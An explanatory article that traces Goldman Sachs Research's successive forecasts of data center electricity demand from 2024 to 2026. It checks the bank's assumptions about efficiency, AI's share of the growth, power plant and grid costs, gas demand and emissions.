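# Goldman Sachs Research forecasts of data center power demand

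## Reading the forecast: what Goldman predicted from 2024 to 2026

Data centers are buildings full of servers that store data and run software, and they use electricity to power and cool those servers. In April 2024, Goldman Sachs Research, the division of the American investment bank that writes forecasts for investors, predicted that the world's data centers would use 160% more electricity in 2030 than in 2023. The bank has raised the forecast several times since, most recently in September 2026. It has also changed the year from which it measures the increase, so the old and new percentages can't be compared directly.

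The 2024 forecast predicted a break from the recent trend. Between 2015 and 2019, data centers' workload nearly tripled, yet their electricity use stayed at about 200 terawatt-hours a year, according to *AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand*, Goldman Sachs' public summary of 14 May 2024. More efficient equipment had offset the extra work. Goldman's analysts thought those savings were running out just as AI added a new source of demand.

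### Who made the forecast, and for whom

Three teams wrote the reports behind that summary, and two of the reports came out on 28 April 2024. *AI, data centers and the coming US power demand surge* (Davenport, Singer and colleagues, 2024) covers the United States and what its utilities would have to build. *AI/data centers' global power surge and the Sustainability impact* (Singer, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) covers the world and the carbon emissions. Alberto Gandolfi led the third report, on Europe. The 160% in both April reports is a single estimate, because Davenport's US utilities team took its scenarios from the model that Singer's sustainability team had built.

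Goldman wrote the reports for people choosing shares. Davenport and colleagues argue that investors had overlooked the utilities, renewable energy companies and industrial firms that would supply the new demand, and they highlight 16 stocks that Goldman rated "Buy". Goldman warns on the first page of each report that it does and seeks business with the companies its analysts cover, and that this could affect the report's objectivity.

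According to the disclosures at the back of Davenport's report, Goldman was acting as financial adviser to Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, on an announced "strategic matter". The report also includes a case study of how Dominion coped with the data centers of Northern Virginia, although Goldman did not rate its shares. Analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, which include investment banking revenue. Goldman forbids analysts to own shares in the companies they cover. In the previous twelve months, the bank had provided investment banking services to 64% of the companies it rated Buy and 41% of those it rated Sell.

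None of this shows that anyone distorted a forecast, and US rules require many of these disclosures. Still, the bank stood to gain from enthusiasm about building power plants and grids. Its later upward revisions don't independently confirm the earlier forecasts, since they come from the same bank.

### The 2024 numbers

Goldman gives a central "base case", a low "bear case" and a high "bull case". All three include AI and all other data center work except cryptocurrency. Goldman expected AI to account for about a fifth of data center power use in 2030.

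| Forecast of April 2024 | Bear case | Base case | Bull case |
|---|---|---|---|
| World: growth in data center use, 2023 to 2030 | 80% | 160% | 240% |
| World: extra use in 2030 | 330 TWh | 650 TWh | 1,000 TWh |
| US: data center use in 2030 | 276 TWh | 398 TWh | 533 TWh |
| US: data centers' share of all electricity demand in 2030 | 5% | 8% | 11% |

In the base case, data centers' share of electricity use rises from 1–2% to 3–4% worldwide and from about 3% to 8% in the United States. The bull case adds three times as much electricity demand as the bear case, so quoting the 160% figure alone omits most of the uncertainty the analysts described.

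Davenport and colleagues expected total US electricity demand to reach 5,036 TWh in 2030, growing 2.4% a year from 2022 after a decade of roughly no growth. Data centers accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that 2.4%. The team's previous forecast was 4,733 TWh, with growth of 1.7% a year. The new forecast was higher because the team explicitly included data centers and AI in the model.

The 2.4% is a compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would take US demand from its 2022 level to its 2030 level. Over those eight years it adds up to about 21%. Goldman's public summary leaves out the words "a year", so demand appears to rise by only 2.4% in total. Singer and colleagues also give a US growth rate of 2.7%, which covers only the five years to 2030, when they expected growth to be faster.

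### Terawatt-hours and gigawatts

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity equal to a billion kilowatt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use or production. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh.

If the forecast increase of 650 TWh is 160% of what data centers used in 2023, they used about 406 TWh that year (650 ÷ 1.6) and will use about 1,056 TWh in 2030 (406 + 650). "Up 160%" therefore means 2.6 times as much, not 1.6 times. For the United States, 398 TWh spread evenly over the year is an average load of about 45 GW (398 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours).

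Average load is different from capacity, which is the most a data center can draw, or a power plant can produce, at one moment. Readers of Davenport's report could easily confuse the two because three similar-looking figures follow from it: 45 GW of average data center load in 2030, 28.7 GW of growth in that load, and 47 GW of new power plant capacity to help serve the growth.

A later Goldman forecast shows how much load and capacity can differ. In *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), Goldman Sachs' commodities analysts expect US data centers to have about 95 GW of capacity by the end of 2027. They assume the centers will use 70% of it, which gives 66 GW of demand. Quoting the 95 GW as demand would overstate it by more than 40%.

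Goldman's teams do not always seem to mean the same thing by "usage". In Goldman Sachs' *AI to drive 165% increase in data center power demand by 2030* (2025), James Schneider's team puts worldwide usage at 55 GW, capacity at 59 GW, and capacity at the end of 2030 at 122 GW. But growth of 165% on Singer's 406 TWh would give an average load of about 123 GW in 2030, which would require every data center in the world to run at full capacity all year. The most likely explanation is that Schneider's 55 GW counts the capacity customers have taken up, whether or not they are drawing all of it, since 55 out of 59 is close to the occupancy rates in the same article. Gigawatt figures from one Goldman team and terawatt-hour figures from another need a check like this before they are combined.

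### How the forecast moved

The first revision was tiny. On 3 November 2024, in *AI/data centers' global power surge*, Rangan, Davenport and colleagues (2024) wrote that they "continue to see" growth of 165%, although the April figure had been 160%. The difference is about 20 TWh, within the rounding of the original estimate. They gave no reason for the change and left the main US figures alone. In February 2025 Goldman repeated the number as "as much as" 165%, with 50% by 2027. That wording makes a central estimate sound like a maximum, whereas Rangan and colleagues had thought AI was more likely to push demand above the estimate than below it.

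The move to 175% is harder to date because the bank's page for that forecast, *Data center power demand*, is undated. Goldman was using the figure by 5 December 2025, in *Accelerating power demand from data centers poised to boost new energy technologies*. It probably made the change between February and December of that year.

Singer's report of 23 February 2026 made a larger revision, raising the growth forecast to 220%, and Goldman published the figure on 4 March in *AI/Data Center Power Demand* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *AI capital expenditures surge, the power grid is under more pressure* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons: Goldman's technology analysts expected more shipments of AI servers, companies were using more power-hungry servers to run finished AI models, and data center construction was speeding up.

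Goldman's analysts discussed the September 2026 revision on the bank's podcast. Two Chinese news reports give the revised forecast for worldwide growth as 170%, now measured from 2025. They are 东方财富网's *高盛：AI新增用电堪比“再添一个日本” 瓶颈在于设备、人力与民意* (2026), on the financial portal Eastmoney, and 赵's *高盛警告：AI能源需求相当于"再造一个日本"，涡轮机、变压器与政治阻力成最大瓶颈*, on the site Wallstreetcn.

| Date | Region | Forecast | Base year | Stated reason |
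|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2024 | World | Use up 160% by 2030 | 2023 | More demand from AI and other work; slower efficiency gains |
| 3 November 2024 | World | Up 165% by 2030 | 2023 | None for the change |
| 4 February 2025 | World | Up 50% by 2027 and as much as 165% by 2030 | 2023 | None for the change from 160% |
| By 5 December 2025 | World | Up 175% by 2030 | 2023 | None found |
| 23 February 2026 (public page 4 March) | World | Up 220%, or 905 TWh, by 2030 | 2023 | More AI servers, more powerful servers, faster construction |
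| September 2026 | World | Up 170% by 2030, previously 117% | 2025 | AI use and technology companies' spending growing faster than efficiency |
| September 2026 | US | Demand of 108 GW in 2030, previously 83 GW | None (a level) | More planned and unfinished projects; fewer vacancies |

In May 2026, Goldman's commodities analysts forecast 66 GW of US data center power demand in 2027. Their forecast did not replace the one from Goldman's equity analysts, who at the time expected only 50 GW for the same year, according to valley.town's *US Data Center Power Demand Likely to Surge* (2026). The equity team uses project data compiled by 451 Research, a research firm owned by S&P Global, while the commodities team uses construction schedules compiled by the data company Aterio. The two forecasts differ by 16 GW, so the phrase "Goldman's forecast" is ambiguous unless the team is named.

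The equity analysts' February report put US data center capacity at 95 GW in 2030, while the commodities analysts expect it to reach that level by the end of 2027. According to the newest note, which Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) covered on 25 November, another 52 GW of capacity could come online in 2028.

News outlets also sometimes repeat Goldman's old forecasts after it has revised them. On 27 October 2025, The Tribune's *AI Data centers to drive 160% surge in power demand by 2030* presented the original 160% as news, almost a year after Goldman had raised it to 165%. The headline also attributes the growth to AI data centers, although Goldman's forecast covered all data centers.

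### Why 170% is more than 220%

Goldman raised its forecast between March and September, even though the predicted increase went from 220% to 170%. In March it measured the increase from 2023, and in September from 2025, when data centers already used far more electricity. The same level of use in 2030 is therefore a smaller percentage increase.

To convert a forecast from one base year to the other, multiply:

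2030 use ÷ 2023 use = (2030 use ÷ 2025 use) × (2025 use ÷ 2023 use)

The March forecast offers a way to estimate the last ratio. 东方财富网 gives Goldman's March figure as 117% growth from 2025, and Goldman's own March page gives 220% growth from 2023. If these describe the same forecast, then 3.2 times the 2023 level equals 2.17 times the 2025 level, and use in 2025 was about 1.47 times use in 2023. The September forecast of 2.7 times the 2025 level would then be 2.7 × 1.47, or just under 4 times the 2023 level, which is growth of roughly 300% from 2023.

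That 300% is an inference, and it fails if the 117% and the 220% come from different versions of the model. A comparison with Goldman's capacity estimate supports it. If 905 TWh is a 220% increase, demand was about 411 TWh in 2023. Combined with the 117%, that implies about 607 TWh in 2025, an average load of 69 GW. Wallstreetcn reports that Goldman estimated world capacity in 2025 at 74 GW, and a load that close to capacity is plausible for a market with very few vacancies.

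The September forecast comes to about 1,640 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, above both the original base case of 1,056 TWh and the original bull case, which works out at about 1,400 TWh. Even without converting to a 2023 baseline, the change in forecast growth from 117% to 170% over six months raises expected use in 2030 by about a quarter, provided Goldman left its 2025 estimate unchanged.

### Is the 108 GW load or capacity?

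Both Chinese reports call the US figure of 108 GW "demand" without defining the term. Average load is the better reading. If the previous figure, 83 GW, was an average load, it would amount to 727 TWh over a year. Webull's *AI Power Boom Is 'Accelerating'*, a weak source because it reposts a Benzinga story written partly with AI tools, gives a similar figure of about 750 TWh for US data centers in 2030 under the February forecast. A rougher calculation also gives a similar total. Goldman assigned 60% of the 905 TWh increase to the United States, and adding the roughly 150 TWh that US data centers used in 2023 gives about 690 TWh. The 83 GW figure is also well below the 95 GW that Goldman gave in February for US capacity in 2030.

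In its September reports, Goldman expects data centers to have about 30 GW of on-site gas plants in 2030, delivering a little over 20 GW. Goldman puts this at about 20% of data center demand. Since 20 GW is 19% of the 108 GW demand figure, the percentage compares power delivered with power used.

Some doubt remains about whether the 108 GW is average load, because Goldman cited falling vacancy rates as a reason for the increase, and vacancy rates measure unrented capacity. If it is average load, yearly use would be about 946 TWh. If it is rented capacity and the centers drew 70% of it, the average load would be 76 GW and yearly use about 660 TWh. Both figures exceed the 533 TWh in the April 2024 bull case.

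## Checking the demand estimate and AI's share of it

Singer's demand model multiplies the amount of computing by its power intensity, the electricity used per unit of computing. The result depends heavily on how fast power intensity falls, and the evidence on that is limited.

### Why efficiency stopped offsetting growth

Data center electricity use stayed flat from 2015 to 2019 while workloads nearly tripled, growing about 30% a year, so power intensity across the whole industry must have fallen by almost a quarter annually. In cloud data centers, including those of "hyperscalers" such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, it fell about 15% a year. The rest of the saving came from companies moving work out of their own server rooms and into the cloud, which uses far less electricity for the same task.

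In an interview in *Gen AI*, an issue of Goldman's Top of Mind series (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), former Microsoft vice president of energy Brian Janous credits the move to cloud and hyperscale centers with most of the decade's efficiency gains. Those centers handled more than 90% of the work by 2020, so the industry can't repeat most of that saving.

Singer and colleagues inferred that efficiency gains slowed sharply after 2020. They estimated that data centers used about 240 TWh in 2020, and used the International Energy Agency (IEA) figure of 350 TWh for 2022. By these figures, electricity use grew about 21% a year, nearly as fast as workloads, implying efficiency gains of only 1–2% a year.

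Nobody measured this slowdown directly. The analysts acknowledge that companies don't report the necessary data consistently. The totals for the two years also come from different sources. If the 2022 total had been 300 TWh, the same calculation would give efficiency gains of nearly 9% a year.

### Computing other than AI

Goldman's analysts expected ordinary workloads to grow 12–18% a year in 2026–30, down from 20–25% since 2017. They assumed that AI would mostly add to these workloads and replace few existing searches or other tasks. With efficiency gains of 3% a year, they estimated 450 TWh of extra electricity use between 2023 and 2030. Their low case of 225 TWh assumes gains of 7% a year, and their high case of 650 TWh assumes none.

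A short formula comes close to all three results. It starts from about 400 TWh of non-AI use in 2023 and has workloads growing 14.8% a year, a rate chosen here to match the base case:

2030 use = 400 TWh × (1.148 × (1 − yearly efficiency gain))⁷

| Yearly efficiency gain | Extra use by 2030, from the formula | Goldman's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 652 TWh | 650 TWh (bull case) |
| 3% | 450 TWh | 450 TWh (base case) |
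| 7% | 233 TWh | 225 TWh (bear case) |
| 15%, as in 2015–19 | −63 TWh | None |

The efficiency assumption alone can therefore explain almost the whole range. Raising it from 3% to 7% removes about 220 TWh, which is more than all the growth Goldman expected from AI.

### AI servers

The analysts combined two methods to estimate AI's power demand. The first is based on the number of AI servers in use. Goldman's technology analysts expected shipments of these servers to grow 76% a year in 2024–26, and the model assumes each server runs for five years. It separates high-power servers, used mainly to train AI models, from low-power ones, used more for inference (running a finished model), and assumes efficiency gains of 5–8% a year.

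The other method starts from a forecast of AI computing demand by Goldman analysts who cover Chinese internet and telecom companies, and it assumes gains of 8–15% a year. Singer's team gave more weight to the server count but did not publish the exact weights. The combined estimate was about 200 TWh of growth by 2030, with a range of 110 to 330 TWh.

Davenport and colleagues also list the specifications of Nvidia's servers, which make gains of 5–8% look slow. A petaFLOPS is a quadrillion operations per second.

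| Nvidia server | Computing speed | Maximum power | Power per petaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX A100 | 5 petaFLOPS | 6.5 kW | 1.30 kW |
| DGX H100 | 32 petaFLOPS | 10.2 kW | 0.32 kW |
| DGX B200 | 72 petaFLOPS | 14.3 kW | 0.20 kW |

Power intensity fell by 85% over these generations, although each server's power draw more than doubled. The table overstates the improvement because Nvidia quotes the speed of the two newer machines in a less precise number format that the A100 doesn't support. Goldman also had reason to assume slower gains because older servers stay in use for years after a better one appears. The latest improvement was also smaller. According to Wallstreetcn, Goldman found that Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers deliver 16% more training speed per unit of maximum power than the previous generation, while each server can draw 68% more power.

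The AI estimate's assumption that inference would hold down electricity use now looks less secure. In 2024 the analysts expected inference to shift the mix towards low-power servers late in the decade. In an episode of Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges* (2026) podcast recorded on 3 March, Singer said the team had thought inference used much less energy per server, but that this was starting to change. George Lee, his colleague at the bank, pointed to AI agents, which generate far more computing work than people typing into chatbots. Goldman still assumes that inference servers draw less power overall than training servers, as Wallstreetcn reported in February, but it has raised its estimate for inference and considers the outcome unsettled.

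### How much of the growth comes from AI

In the 2024 base case, AI accounts for about 20% of data center electricity use in 2030 and 31% of the growth from 2023 (200 of 650 TWh). Goldman titled its public summary "AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand", but in the model, non-AI computing alone would raise electricity use by about 110%.

James Schneider's team gave AI a larger role in the near term. In February 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that data centers worldwide used 55 GW, with cloud computing accounting for 54%, traditional business computing such as email and storage for 32%, and AI for 14%. Schneider expected the total to reach 84 GW by 2027, with AI at 27%, cloud at 50% and traditional work at 23%. AI would grow from about 8 GW to 23 GW and account for just over half of the total increase. In December, his team wrote in *Is There Enough Data Center Capacity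 for AI?* (2025) that it expected AI's share to double to 30% within two years.

These shares aren't directly comparable with Singer's 31%. Schneider's forecast covers a shorter period, and his gigawatt figures probably measure rented capacity rather than electricity used. But both teams attribute a large part of the growth to computing other than AI.

The same confusion surrounds a comparison from September 2026. 金融界's *算力狂飙下的能源悖论？* (2026), on a Chinese financial portal, reports Goldman's claim that the electricity AI adds between the start of 2024 and the end of 2030 will equal Japan's yearly consumption. That figure probably includes non-AI data centers too, as Singer's did in March when he compared the growth with the world's sixth-largest power consumer.

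### What limits the number of servers

Better chips reduce electricity use only if customers buy fewer of them. Singer and colleagues give the example of a customer who plans to buy 10 AI servers, but then a new model comes out that is 10 times as fast and 5 times as expensive. The last column below also assumes that the new server draws twice as much power, roughly the increase from Nvidia's A100 to its B200. This assumption is not in Goldman's example.

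| What limits the customer | Servers bought | Spending | Computing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| Budget | 2 | Unchanged | 2 times | 0.4 times |
| Demand for computing | 1 | Half | Unchanged | 0.2 times |

Electricity use for the same chip varies tenfold depending on how the customer responds. On these numbers, a customer with a fixed budget uses less electricity than before. Total use can still rise if budgets grow or if customers keep their old servers running.

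Goldman's 2024 base case assumed that budgets would limit spending on AI servers. The analysts expected revenue from these servers to level off in 2027–30 and the number in operation to keep growing as buyers moved to cheaper machines. In their chart, that revenue stays below $250 billion a year throughout.

Spending figures reported since then make flat server sales after 2027 unlikely. Xinhua (November 2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers. At that pace, Nvidia alone would sell about $430 billion of data center equipment in a year. In September, Goldman raised its forecast of hyperscalers' capital spending from $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion for 2027, and from $1.5 trillion to $2.1 trillion for 2029, according to 金融界. Those totals include buildings and other equipment as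 well as servers.

Budgets may still be the limit, but at a much higher level than Goldman assumed. According to Wallstreetcn, the bank expected in February that hyperscalers would spend 87% of their 2026 operating cash flow on capital investment and research.

### The ChatGPT comparison

The best-known claim in Goldman's 2024 reports is that a ChatGPT query uses 6 to 10 times as much power as a Google search, illustrated with 2.9 watt-hours (Wh) against 0.3 Wh. The figures came from the research firm SemiAnalysis and from Google. They have little bearing on the forecast, because they are not an input to the server count, which would be the same however many queries each server answered.

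Later estimates are much lower. In February 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a typical query to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, used about 0.3 Wh. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh. Both are close to the old figure for a search. Queries with long documents can use many times more. Epoch AI estimated about 2.5 Wh for a query with 10,000 tokens of input (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

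Chatbot questions could hardly account for the AI forecast. At 2.9 Wh per question, 200 TWh a year would power about 190 billion questions a day, or 23 for every person on Earth. At 0.24 Wh, it would power about 280 per person. The forecast makes sense only if most of the electricity goes to training, agents, video and other heavier work.

### Comparing the estimates with measured use

In the Top of Mind issue edited by Nathan and Grimberg, Goldman commodities strategist Hongcen Wei looked for the effect of data centers on actual electricity use in Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of them. Commercial electricity use there rose 37% from 2016 to 2023, while residential and industrial use fell slightly.

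Wei estimated how much electricity Virginia's commercial sector would have used without the data center boom, based on the relation between commercial use in Virginia and in the United States from 2010 to 2016. The estimate for 2023 was 5.4 GW, and actual use was 7.6 GW. He attributed the 2.2 GW difference, equal to 15% of the state's total electricity use, to data centers.

Wei's estimate of 2.2 GW is well below the 3.4 GW that Davenport and colleagues show for data centers in the territory of Dominion, the state's main utility. Part of the gap may be the difference between average use and the demand a utility plans for. But Wei's method also leaves out data centers whose demand was already part of the pattern before 2016. Dominion's data center load was 0.9 GW in 2017 and grew by 2.4 GW over the next six years, close to Wei's result. His estimate is therefore better read as growth since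 2016 than as total data center demand.

Goldman's forecast that US data centers will use 398 TWh in 2030, after growth of 15% a year, implies that they used about 150 TWh in 2023. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimated 176 TWh for that year in its December 2024 report, so Goldman's starting point may have been about 15% too low. The laboratory expected between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. Goldman's 2024 base case implies about 300 TWh that year, which is below that range.

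Goldman's later figures point the same way. The growth rate in its 2024 forecast gives an average US load of about 23 GW in 2025, but Goldman Sachs' May 2026 article reports its commodities analysts' estimate of 31 GW for that year. That estimate assumes 70% use. The equity analysts counted only 32 GW of US capacity in 2025. At 70% use, the load would be about 22 GW, almost exactly what the 2024 forecast implies. If those centers ran nearly full, as Goldman's worldwide figures imply, it would be about 30 GW. In either case, demand has grown faster than forecast. IT之家's *高盛：美国数据中心建设热潮有望持续至2028年，推高电力与天然气需求* (2026) cites Goldman's estimate that US data center demand had grown nearly 30% so far that year.

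### Other forecasts and the case for lower numbers

Columbia Business School (2026) compares forecasts of world data center electricity use in 2030, which range from 612 to 1,591 TWh. It attributes the spread to uncertain efficiency gains, inconsistent reporting and different modeling methods. Goldman's original forecast of 1,056 TWh was about 12% above the IEA's base case of 945 TWh, published in 2025. Goldman's September 2026 forecast of roughly 1,640 TWh is higher than any in Columbia's comparison.

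Sceptics can point to a 1999 Forbes article in which Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted that the digital economy would use half of US electricity within a decade. Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley, and his colleagues found that Huber and Mills had overstated the internet's electricity use at the time about eightfold. In 2010, data centers still used only around 2% of the country's electricity. Koomey also co-wrote the 2020 study by Eric Masanet and colleagues that Goldman used for its history of flat demand. He has long warned against extrapolating a short burst of growth many years ahead, particularly when companies publish little data and efficiency is changing quickly.

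This objection applies to Goldman's model, where the estimated slowdown in efficiency depends on two uncertain totals. In the Top of Mind issue, Davenport names two risks to the forecast, more efficient hardware and customers who overestimate how much power they will need.

Goldman replies that cheaper computing creates more uses for it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. According to 金融界, Goldman's analysts said in September that customers had become more careful with tokens but had not cut their technology budgets.

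Recent spending data partly support them. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) looked at a panel of business customers compiled by the payments company Ramp. Their token use grew 11.1-fold, and their spending grew 4.7-fold even though the cost per token had fallen by more than half.

Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, is less convinced that cheaper tokens will pay for the data centers. He writes that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but prices have fallen almost as fast. One of Goldman's trading desks, which is separate from its research arm, raised a similar concern in a note. According to 金融界's *“Token跌穿一美元”的图表刷屏全网* (2026), the note showed token prices falling 29% in a month, so customers would have to use about 41% more tokens to keep revenue level.

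Even when prices fall, electricity use rises if the number of tokens grows faster than the energy used per token falls. But revenue eventually has to pay for new servers, so the sceptics' case is stronger against Goldman's 2026 forecasts than against the original one. The 2024 base case assumed that server sales would level off, and US demand has probably exceeded it. The September forecast accompanies an expectation that hyperscalers will still be increasing their spending in 2029.

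## Converting demand into power plants, grid spending and emissions

In April 2024, Davenport's team estimated that the United States would need to build 47 GW of new power plants, at a cost of about $50 billion. Besides demand, these estimates depend on how much power existing plants can supply and how much new ones cost to build. Goldman has since changed both assumptions.

### From 28.7 GW of demand to 47 GW of plants

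In the 2024 base case, US data centers use about 251 TWh more electricity per year by 2030, an average load of 28.7 GW. Davenport and colleagues assumed that existing plants could supply 51% of this by running more. They based that share on where they expected data centers to be built and on the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's regional forecasts of spare capacity. New plants would have to supply the other 49%, or about 14 GW.

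Plants don't run at full power all year, so 14 GW of average output requires much more than 14 GW of capacity. A plant's capacity factor is its actual yearly output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. It is high for combined-cycle gas plants, which use the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, and low for gas peakers, which are simpler plants that run mostly when demand is high.

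| New plants | Capacity | Capacity factor | Average output | Cost per kW | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 9 GW | 63% | 5.7 GW | $1,000 | $9 billion |
| Gas peakers | 19 GW | 15% | 2.9 GW | $750 | $14 billion |
| Solar | 13 GW | 27% | 3.5 GW | $1,300 | $17 billion |
| Wind | 6 GW | 35% | 2.1 GW | $1,600 | $10 billion |
| All | 47 GW | 30% | About 14 GW | $1,060 | $50 billion |

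The two figures are consistent because 47 GW is capacity and 14 GW is average output. The gas plants alone could deliver 28 GW, enough to supply the full 14 GW on a windless night.

The report describes the mix as 40% combined-cycle gas, 20% peakers, 25% solar and 15% wind. Those percentages only fit the electricity produced. Applying them to the 47 GW of capacity would give 19 GW of combined-cycle plants, twice the number in Goldman's model.

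### How spare capacity and building costs change the result

Goldman's bear case needs 23 GW of new plants costing $24 billion, and its bull case needs 57 GW costing $65 billion. These cases vary the demand for electricity. They don't show what happens if existing plants have less to spare, but scaling the base case does:

| Share of new demand that needs new plants | New capacity | Cost at 2024 prices |
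|---|---|---|
| 49% (Goldman's 2024 assumption) | 47 GW | $50 billion |
| 60% | 58 GW | $61 billion |
| 100% | 96 GW | $102 billion |

According to the news site LatestLY, Goldman had moved to 60% by 2025 and expected peakers to supply 30% of the new power instead of 20%. If those shares again refer to electricity produced, the same 28.7 GW of demand would need about 66 GW of plants, because peakers are idle most of the time.

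Construction has also become much more expensive. John Ketchum, chief executive of the energy company NextEra, said in 2025 that a combined-cycle plant would cost about $2,400 per kilowatt, compared with $785 for the one his company finished in 2022. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a paper from the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, assumes $2,500 per kilowatt for new power of any kind. At that price, the original 47 GW would cost about $118 billion.

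Lee and Greenbaum's own total is $358 billion of power investment from 2026 to 2031, which they present as a scenario, not a forecast. They derive it from forecasts of Nvidia's sales rather than by updating the $50 billion figure. Dividing the total by their cost per kilowatt gives 143 GW, exactly the data center capacity they expect companies to build, so they assume that none of the power will come from spare capacity at existing plants.

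Another figure, 72 GW of additional US power through 2030, appears in *The advancement of agentic AI faces critical physical bottlenecks*, a news summary of a Goldman report dated 13 May 2026. That report appears to be Seevers, Tofsky and McConathy (2026), in *Investing in the Architecture of AI's Future*, whose authors work in Goldman's investment and banking businesses, not its research arm. The summary equates the 72 GW with 72 large nuclear plants, which suggests round-the-clock output. If so, the figure is more comparable with the 28.7 GW than with the 47 GW.

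The September 2026 forecast of 108 GW implies far more power plant construction than the 2024 report did. If 108 GW is average load, demand grows by about 91 GW from 2023. At the 2024 report's ratio of new plants to demand growth, that would require roughly 150 GW of new plants, costing about $370 billion at $2,500 per kilowatt. If 108 GW is rented capacity that the centers use at 70%, the same method gives closer to 100 GW of new plants and $240 billion. Both estimates are probably too low, because the country's spare capacity can't triple along with demand.

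### Wider sums for the grid

Much larger totals appear in the same report and often get quoted as the cost of powering AI.

| Spending through 2030 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US power plants | $665 billion | All new plants, including replacements for retiring coal |
| Part of that for data centers | $50 billion | The 47 GW |
| US grid | $720 billion | All transmission (about $260 billion) and local distribution (about $465 billion) |
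| Transmission for data centers | $19 billion | A rough estimate from one auction |

The last figure comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM awarded $5 billion of transmission projects to support 7.5 GW of expected data center demand, and Davenport and colleagues applied the same ratio to 28.7 GW. But PJM also needed those projects because 11 GW of power plants were due to retire. On the other hand, most of the projects used existing routes, and lines elsewhere could cost more.

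Goldman's bankers reuse the grid estimate in *Powering the AI Era* (2025), where a chart shows more than $700 billion of investment. Most of the money would replace old equipment, protect lines from storms and serve other customers, which readers could easily miss in a brochure about AI.

Singer and colleagues report that Alberto Gandolfi's team expected EU electricity demand to grow 3.7% a year over the five years to 2030, after a decade of no growth. Goldman's public summary of May 2024 puts grid spending over the following decade at nearly €800 billion, and spending on wind and solar at nearly €850 billion. Those sums also cover electric cars, heating and the replacement of fossil fuels, so, like the American totals, they don't measure spending on data centers alone.

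### Gas and pipelines

Davenport and colleagues estimated that data centers would add 3.3 billion cubic feet a day to US gas demand by 2030. They based this on gas supplying 60% of the full 28.7 GW, including power from existing plants, which burn more fuel when they run more. This would raise gas use by US power plants by about 10%, but it is much smaller than the expected growth in liquefied gas exports, from about 12 to 25 billion cubic feet a day.

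The estimate may be too low even for the 2024 demand forecast. It assumes that renewables supply 40% of the new demand, including the half that existing plants serve. But existing wind and solar farms already produce nearly all they can, so the extra output has to come mainly from gas and coal. If gas supplied that entire half, the estimate would rise to about 4.4 billion cubic feet a day. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) supports this concern with a high-demand scenario in which construction delays leave existing gas and coal plants to cover much of the growth by 2030.

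Pipelines have to carry enough gas for a plant's busiest hours, so Goldman's base case includes 6.1 billion cubic feet a day of new pipeline capacity, although average consumption rises by only 3.3 billion. About three-quarters of that capacity would serve peakers. The cost is about $7 billion if only the new power plants need new pipelines. If all the extra gas needs new pipelines, the capacity required rises to 12.3 billion cubic feet a day and the cost to $15 billion. If gas also replaces the renewables, the capacity required rises to 20.5 billion cubic feet a day and the cost to $25 billion.

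By November 2026, Goldman's commodities analysts had become more confident that gas prices would rise in 2028–30. They estimated that data centers had accounted for more than a third of the year's growth in US electricity demand, according to IT之家. They also warned that policy changes after the midterm elections could slow the increase.

### Who pays

A regulated utility funds its spending by borrowing and selling shares, then charges customers enough to recover that spending plus a return that regulators allow. Davenport and colleagues expected utilities to profit mainly from this return on new plants and lines, since sales to commercial customers such as data centers have relatively low margins.

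The spending figures have grown since 2024. Utilities plan $1.3 trillion of capital spending for 2026–30, according to *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026). Wallstreetcn reports that Goldman expects the regulated utilities it covers to spend about 60% more over the next five years than over the last five. The utilities would raise 30–50% of the extra financing by selling shares, which limits their debt but spreads future profits across more owners.

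How much of this reaches household bills depends on the contracts that utilities sign with data centers. *Powering the AI Era* describes contracts that make a customer pay for an agreed amount of power even if it uses less, and others that require money up front. These protect households if a utility builds for a data center that never opens. Goldman's bankers, whose firm finances this kind of project, write that utilities are structuring deals such as Entergy's with Meta so that existing customers don't pay the new customer's costs. Regulators will have to check that the protection works.

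The same brochure notes that the average US electricity bill rose 23% between 2019 and 2024. Overall consumer prices rose almost as much, so the increase is weak evidence that data centers raised bills.

Contracts for new plants also don't protect households from higher market prices. Goldman expects existing plants to meet half of the new demand, and data centers compete with other customers for those plants' output. According to PJM's independent market monitor, data center demand accounted for $9.3 billion of the cost of an auction that secured power plant capacity for 2025–26. Goldman's $50 billion figure excludes such costs.

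According to Wallstreetcn, Goldman expected in February 2026 that more contracts would "ring-fence" data centers, so that other customers would not bear the centers' costs or reliability risks. Mills reports that by October technology companies were considering paying directly for power plants and transmission lines.

### The emissions estimate

Singer and colleagues expected the world's data centers to emit 215–220 million tons more carbon dioxide in 2030 than in 2022, roughly doubling their annual emissions. The increase equals about 0.6% of the world's energy emissions. Measured from 2023, emissions rise 50% in the bear case and 210% in the bull case.

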